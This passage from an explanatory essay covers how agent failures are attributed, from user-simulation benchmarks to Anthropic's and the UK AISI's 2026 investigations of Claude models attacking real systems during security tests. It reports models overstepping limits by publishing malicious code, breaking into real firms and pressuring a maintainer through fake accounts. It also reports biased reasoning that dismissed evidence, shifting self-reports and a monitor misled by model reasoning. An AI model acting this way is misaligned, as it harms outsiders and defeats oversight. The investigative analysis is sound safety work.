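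*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes two patterns that a list of agents' mistakes can easily miss. In one, the user doesn't correct an agent's wrong inference, just as the teacher didn't. In the other, the user describes something imprecisely and the agent believes it although it had a tool to check. Both the user and the agent contribute to these failures, but the paper's list of failure types covers only the agent's decisions and excludes cases where the user deliberately broke the task.

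### Measuring the cost of working through a user

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measures coordination without labelling any steps. It simulates technical support for a mobile phone company, with one language model as the agent and another as the user. The agent can look up the account and, for example, enable roaming. Only the user can see the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode, so the agent has to ask the user to do these things and understand the reply.

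In a comparison version, the agent controls everything, including the phone. If it still fails, the cause cannot be a misunderstanding with the user. The table shows the share of tasks the agents solved in a single attempt. The figures in the middle column are the result with a user plus the reported gap.

| Model | With a user to guide | In control of everything | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% | 18 points |
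| o4-mini | 42% | 67% | 25 points |

GPT-4.1 failed in 66 of every 100 attempts with a user and 48 of every 100 without one. Most of its failures would probably have happened anyway, and about 18 per 100 attempts come from having to work through the user. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do much better, but the same comparison works for any model.

In a third version, the agent knows the exact sequence of actions that solves the problem but still has to guide the user through the steps the user must take. This removes most of the reasoning and leaves the communication. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1.

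The gap measures more than coordination. An agent in control of everything also receives a written summary of the problem and the criteria for success, which may help it as much as the user's absence does. The simulated user also causes some of the failures. Reviewers found that it made a mistake that ruled out success in 3 of 50 phone-support conversations, so at that rate such mistakes could account for up to 6 percentage points of the gap.

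Like a trial of AI advice, the comparison gives an average and doesn't show which failed conversations would have succeeded without the user. It also doesn't show whether the agent explained badly or the user misunderstood. However, Barres and colleagues also varied the user, and agents tended to do better with one described as familiar with phones than with one who had little technical knowledge, so at least part of the result depended on the user.

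### Labelling the user's mistakes

Some benchmarks treat the user as a possible cause of failure. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a language model reads each conversation and records who made each error, when, and how serious it was. It distinguishes user errors that hindered the agent from those that helped it succeed when it should not have. The second category matters because errors on both sides can go unnoticed when a run counts as a success. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) also assigns each error to the agent or the user. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) proposes nine sources of failure, including the agent, the environment, the evaluator and the stand-in for the human, and lets a reviewer name a main cause and contributing ones.

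In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a language model plays the user, and a serious "user error" means that it departed from its role, for instance by inventing details for an identity check. Annotators found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. The low number shows that the simulation was reliable, which is what the researchers wanted to know, but it is no evidence that real customers seldom cause failures. A simulated user that follows its instructions may also never get tired or start approving things without reading them, so tests of this kind can miss automation bias altogether.

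*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) comes closer to the teacher's mistake. It labels whether the user noticed that the AI had failed, by looking for corrections, complaints or repeated requests. A failure is "invisible" if the user carries on as though nothing were wrong. The teacher's approval would fit this label. The label records that she missed the error, but not whether she could have caught it. An investigator would need to know about the brochure on her desk to judge that, and the brochure isn't mentioned in the transcript.

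## Claude in misconfigured security tests: replaying a run with the evidence changed

A developer that still has the model can run it again under different conditions and see what it does, rather than use a program to infer this from the failed transcript. Anthropic did this in 2026, after its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests, and within six weeks it had changed its explanation of what went wrong.

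### The incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes incidents that occurred during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into an invented organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information, the "flag". An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two firms. Neither firm noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July.

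Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and described it in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026.

| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It reached the internet early in the run | Published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database |
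| Unreleased research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |
| Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, and a real company had nearly the same name as the invented one | Attacked the real company in four separate runs |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's system. It tried to give up eight times in all |

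People contributed to these joint errors mostly before the runs began. They set up the environment, wrote the prompt and did not arrange live monitoring that would have revealed the problem. The models then worked for 10 to 34 hours without anyone intervening.

### Four possible causes and two attributions

The open connection is the most obvious cause. It may have been an interaction fault between the two firms, if each did what it thought the other expected, but Anthropic's account is too brief to confirm this.

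The prompt is another possible cause. Anthropic set no limits on where the models could look for the flag, and it stated the lack of internet access as a fact. That false statement gave the models a reason to think that anything they could reach must be part of the simulation, whereas an order to stay off the internet would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks testers to phrase such limits as instructions.

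The fault could also lie in the models' reasoning, or in the assumption that the test was sealed, which Anthropic's staff, Irregular and the models all shared at the start. This shared assumption was unusual because, unlike the bank's clerk, who had only the file that misled the system, the models soon received evidence against it from real websites. The people who could have closed the connection did not see that evidence until July.

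In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The company said the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems were simulated. By the end of August, it was describing both a security failure and two faults in the models. In September, it called these faults *biased reasoning*, which means interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action, and *recklessness*, which means being ready to pursue the task even when this could do harm.

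Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In its July account, Anthropic had relied on the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It assumed that Mythos 5 believed what it wrote about the simulation, and that this belief was why it attacked. Either assumption could be wrong, because a model's written reasoning can omit things that influence it, and a model can sincerely believe something without that belief affecting what it does.

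### Reading the evidence out of context

Mythos 5 often took evidence that it was on the real internet as evidence of a realistic simulation. When security companies' scanners installed its package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

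To test whether the model could recognise such evidence at all, Anthropic showed fresh copies of it, one at a time, the outputs that Mythos 5 had received during the run. It did the same with the research model, for the part of the run where that model was testing whether its surroundings were real.

| | Fresh copies: output is from a real system | Original run: real | Original run: simulated | Original run: ambiguous or no view |
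|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

So Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the fresh copies had to answer the question, while the model often didn't raise it in the original run. But this explains little of the gap, because when the model did take a view in the original run, it concluded "simulated" about 98% of the time.

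A larger problem is that the fresh copies saw each output without the prompt or anything else that came before it, so the gap reflects both Anthropic's false statement and the model's own earlier reasoning. Someone with good reason to expect a simulation should require more evidence before deciding that a system is real. Suppose the prompt leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet is real, and each output is twice as likely to appear if it is real as if it is simulated. After one output, the chance is about 1 in 500. After ten independent outputs it is about even, and after 20 it is 99.9%. Mythos 5 could reasonably have dismissed the first few signs, but it took nearly 1,900 actions.

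The outputs are not independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one website could fake many. The probability that the environment is real should therefore rise more slowly as realistic websites accumulate. But a realistic website should not count as evidence *for* a simulation, because it is more likely to appear in the real world than in a simulation.

Another test helps to separate the model's own reasoning from the prompt. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at about action 1,400. The prompt had not changed, and the evidence that the internet was real had grown, so something else in the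 run must have caused the decline. The figure rose to about 40% after the software replaced the transcript with a summary for the second time. It had fallen after the first summary, so the effect may depend on what the summary includes.

These answers are also self-reports, and they changed with how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back the admission and claimed that everything was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called this "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%. It received no new evidence in between, so at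 least one of the two answers was not a sound report of what it believed.

### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Replays can test whether a belief affected a model's behaviour without relying on the model's own account. Anthropic chose a point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue from there several times. Another Claude model simulated the responses to its actions, so nothing reached a real system. Language-model graders then counted how often the tested model persisted.

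The table shows the results for Mythos 5. The first three rows come from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The last three come from points near its harmful actions.

| Change to the transcript | What Mythos 5 did in the replays |
|---|---|
| None | Wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of replays; acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| Added signs that the internet was real | Wrote that the target might be real in about 88%; acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
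| One line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | Never published the package by the original route; looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% |
| Reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope, placed last | Stopped in 90% |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| No reminder | Never stopped |

Weakening Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated didn't reduce its attacks. It should have if that belief had caused them, so this result is the best evidence against the July explanation. In law, someone is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk. A model that writes that its target may be real and then keeps attacking fits that description fairly well.

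But the third row shows that it did matter to the model whether the internet was real. If Mythos 5 had been certain of this from the start, a line saying so should have changed nothing. More plausibly, it carried on as long as it could find a reason to doubt that the internet was real. The line may also have worked partly as an instruction, since saying that a host is not part of the exercise implies that the model should leave it alone.

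At the end of some replays, Anthropic also asked the model whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model said they might in 10% of unedited replays, 17% of those with signs of reality and 3% of those with signs of a simulation. The error ranges for the first two figures overlap, so this is weak evidence that signs of reality made the model more aware of possible harm.

The effect of the reminder is relevant to whether the prompt was a cause. In July, Anthropic thought the model would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had made clear what was in scope. The replays give a reason to doubt this, because a clear limit lost more than half its effect within three turns and the real run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions. But the replays began after the model had started on its plan, and a limit in the original prompt might have stopped it from forming that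 plan.

### How the other models went wrong

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic questioned it during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. Its usual explanation was that the company had probably made an arrangement with the organisers, although on average it put the probability that the company had nothing to do with the exercise at 25%. When Anthropic asked who had granted permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

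The replays support this account. The model acted against the company in about 69% of the unedited replays. Adding a registration record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference (67%). Adding a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and nearly all of those replays involved only reading pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. A developer would want to improve how Mythos 5 weighs evidence that a target is real. Opus 4.7 had already identified the target as real but needed to check whether it had permission.

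In July, Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better, because the research model, the most recent of the three, had recognised a real company and stopped without prompting. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It never did so when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one. Recognising the company therefore mattered, but the original run was not typical.

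Claude might have stopped later in many of the other replays. If each further ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the same reasoning led it to continue every time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which of these cases is closer to the truth.

Anthropic also tried writing the beginning of the model's reasoning. The model stopped every time this opening said the company was real and continued every time it said everything was simulated. But even a neutral opening raised the rate of stopping from 5.5% to 14%. Some of an edit's effect may therefore come from interrupting the model, so replays need a neutral edit for comparison as well as an unedited transcript.

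The exercise had also given the research model no clear way to stop. Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model's target disappeared, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time. The early Opus 4.6 is a clearer case of the same problem, because it tried to stop and a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. Opus 4.6 still chose to break into a stranger's system, but a working way to stop might well have prevented the harm in both cases, and the staff were responsible for providing one.

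### Signals inside the model

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had unwritten doubts about whether its surroundings were simulated. One tool measures how closely the model's internal activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word. Where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, the tool detected activity associated with words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in similar passages. Another tool translates internal activity into short written explanations. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated at 234 actions, and the explanations for 44 of those actions (19%) indicated that the surroundings were real.

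The second tool sometimes invents things, and Anthropic gives no comparison rate for the 19%. The model was also dealing with real websites at the time, so an explanation could mention a real payment page because the page had the features of one. That would show the model had registered those features, but not that it had concluded it was on the real internet.

The tool also described 103 of the model's 2,430 answers to questions as rationalisation, in phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may have an innocent explanation, since the model was in fact writing an argument for continuing. It calls the internal evidence inconclusive on its own, and the replays would support the same conclusions without it.

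### What the replays leave out

A replay that starts midway includes everything the model did before. The model may continue partly because the transcript shows it already acting that way, which would inflate the rates of harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore also ran complete exercises in a simulation, without that history. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the models treated at least part of the situation as fake. But these exercises lack the real evidence that replays preserve, so a model that concludes it is in a simulation is correct.

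The scoring adds uncertainty because Anthropic could not check all of the AI graders' judgements by hand. A grader that is too strict or too lenient will probably be so in every condition, so the comparisons in the table are more reliable than the individual percentages.

The method also tests only one side of the joint error. Anthropic could rerun Claude hundreds of times, but not the conversation in which two firms misunderstood each other. As with the root-cause methods for the Uber crash, investigators learn most about the part their method can test. They could have edited the prompt, but they gave it less attention than the model. Anthropic reports no replay without the false statement about internet access, which would be the most direct test of how much that statement contributed.

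A partial substitute is to put other models in the same position, much as the NTSB asked what an attentive driver would have done. Anthropic gave eight other Claude models the same prompt and the transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The test covered only the next turn. Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, and the other eight all declined more often, from just over half the time to always. So the prompt and the open connection did not make the decision inevitable. However, the other models were reacting to actions they had not taken, which may have made it easier to stop. Opus 5 always declined on this transcript but almost never declined on the research model's transcript.

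### The same model in a test with deliberate internet access

In the summer of 2026, Mythos 5 also attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. An accidental connection therefore could not have caused the attacks. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press him to accept it.

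*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's own replays. AISI edited the summary the model receives when a transcript grows too long, adding up to 16 pieces of information that the project's owner was a real person or that the internet was real. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every replay AISI observed. When AISI also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays.

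This looks worse than Anthropic's result, in which one plain line was enough to stop the original plan. The difference may come from where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line directly before the model's next action, whereas AISI's edits were part of a long summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns.

Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons that Mythos 5 gave for thinking the owner was simulated. In one, it inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers also have. All the clearly invalid reasons they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which they take as evidence of motivated reasoning. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the owner was real, so arguments that he was simulated were more likely to be flawed than arguments that he was real.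 A test with a simulated owner could show whether the model also gives invalid reasons for thinking an owner is real. They also found that Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models that answered the same question, which is more convincing evidence.

AISI's larger evaluation also gives reason to doubt that a better prompt would have been enough. It used 100 simulated scenarios, each with a target described as in scope, and Mythos 5 still tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The rate was 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, but these models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. The lower rates may therefore mean that they are safer, or only that they recognised the test.

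AISI agreed with Anthropic's September account that the model's reasoning was biased. AISI's work is the closest thing to an outside check on that account, but the two groups shared and discussed their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from two separate investigations. AISI was also examining a failure in its own test.

### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the origin of its bad reasoning and did not find a single root cause. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of training episodes early on and 2.0% late, so training did not seem to be rewarding it. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the ground that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Anthropic suspects that a model trained largely in simulations may come to assume it is in one whenever it is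 unsure.

Anthropic did identify one decision that probably made things worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake.

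In a later experiment, Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, this copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. The result suggests that such exercises help, but it doesn't show that the smaller set Anthropic removed would have prevented the incident. It also shows that people's choices about training helped to shape the model's reasoning, so attributing the error to that reasoning doesn't rule out human error.

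### Two explanations that are both true

Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended, and this is almost certainly right, because the models did not have to break out of anything to reach the internet. Mythos 5 also reasoned badly, and it would probably have left real systems alone if it had stopped at the first good evidence that they were real. The harm required both an open connection and a model that carried on, so each passes the "but for" test, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1 under Chockler and Halpern's measure. The replays cannot show that the incidents were "closer" to one kind of failure than the other.

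Only one part of the change between July and September was therefore more than a change of emphasis. Anthropic had explained the models' behaviour by their belief that they were in a simulation, and the replays contradicted this explanation for Mythos 5. The misconfiguration was still as much a cause as before.

The explanations lead to different repairs. Sealing the environment protects outsiders during tests that need no internet, but it doesn't protect them during tests like AISI's or from agents whose ordinary work is online. Those cases depend on the model's judgement and on monitoring, and the model's reasoning can undermine the monitoring too. Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. It had accepted the model's premise that everything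 was simulated, so it was no longer an independent check. Software that searches transcripts for the cause of a failure could be misled in the same way.

Anthropic has engaged METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate all four incidents. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended. METR had published no findings about the incidents by early December 2026, and its reports on Anthropic that autumn covered other matters. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review based only on the company's own document. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For the incident investigation,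 METR can see transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. It could therefore ask how the two firms came to misunderstand each other, which replaying Claude's runs cannot show.
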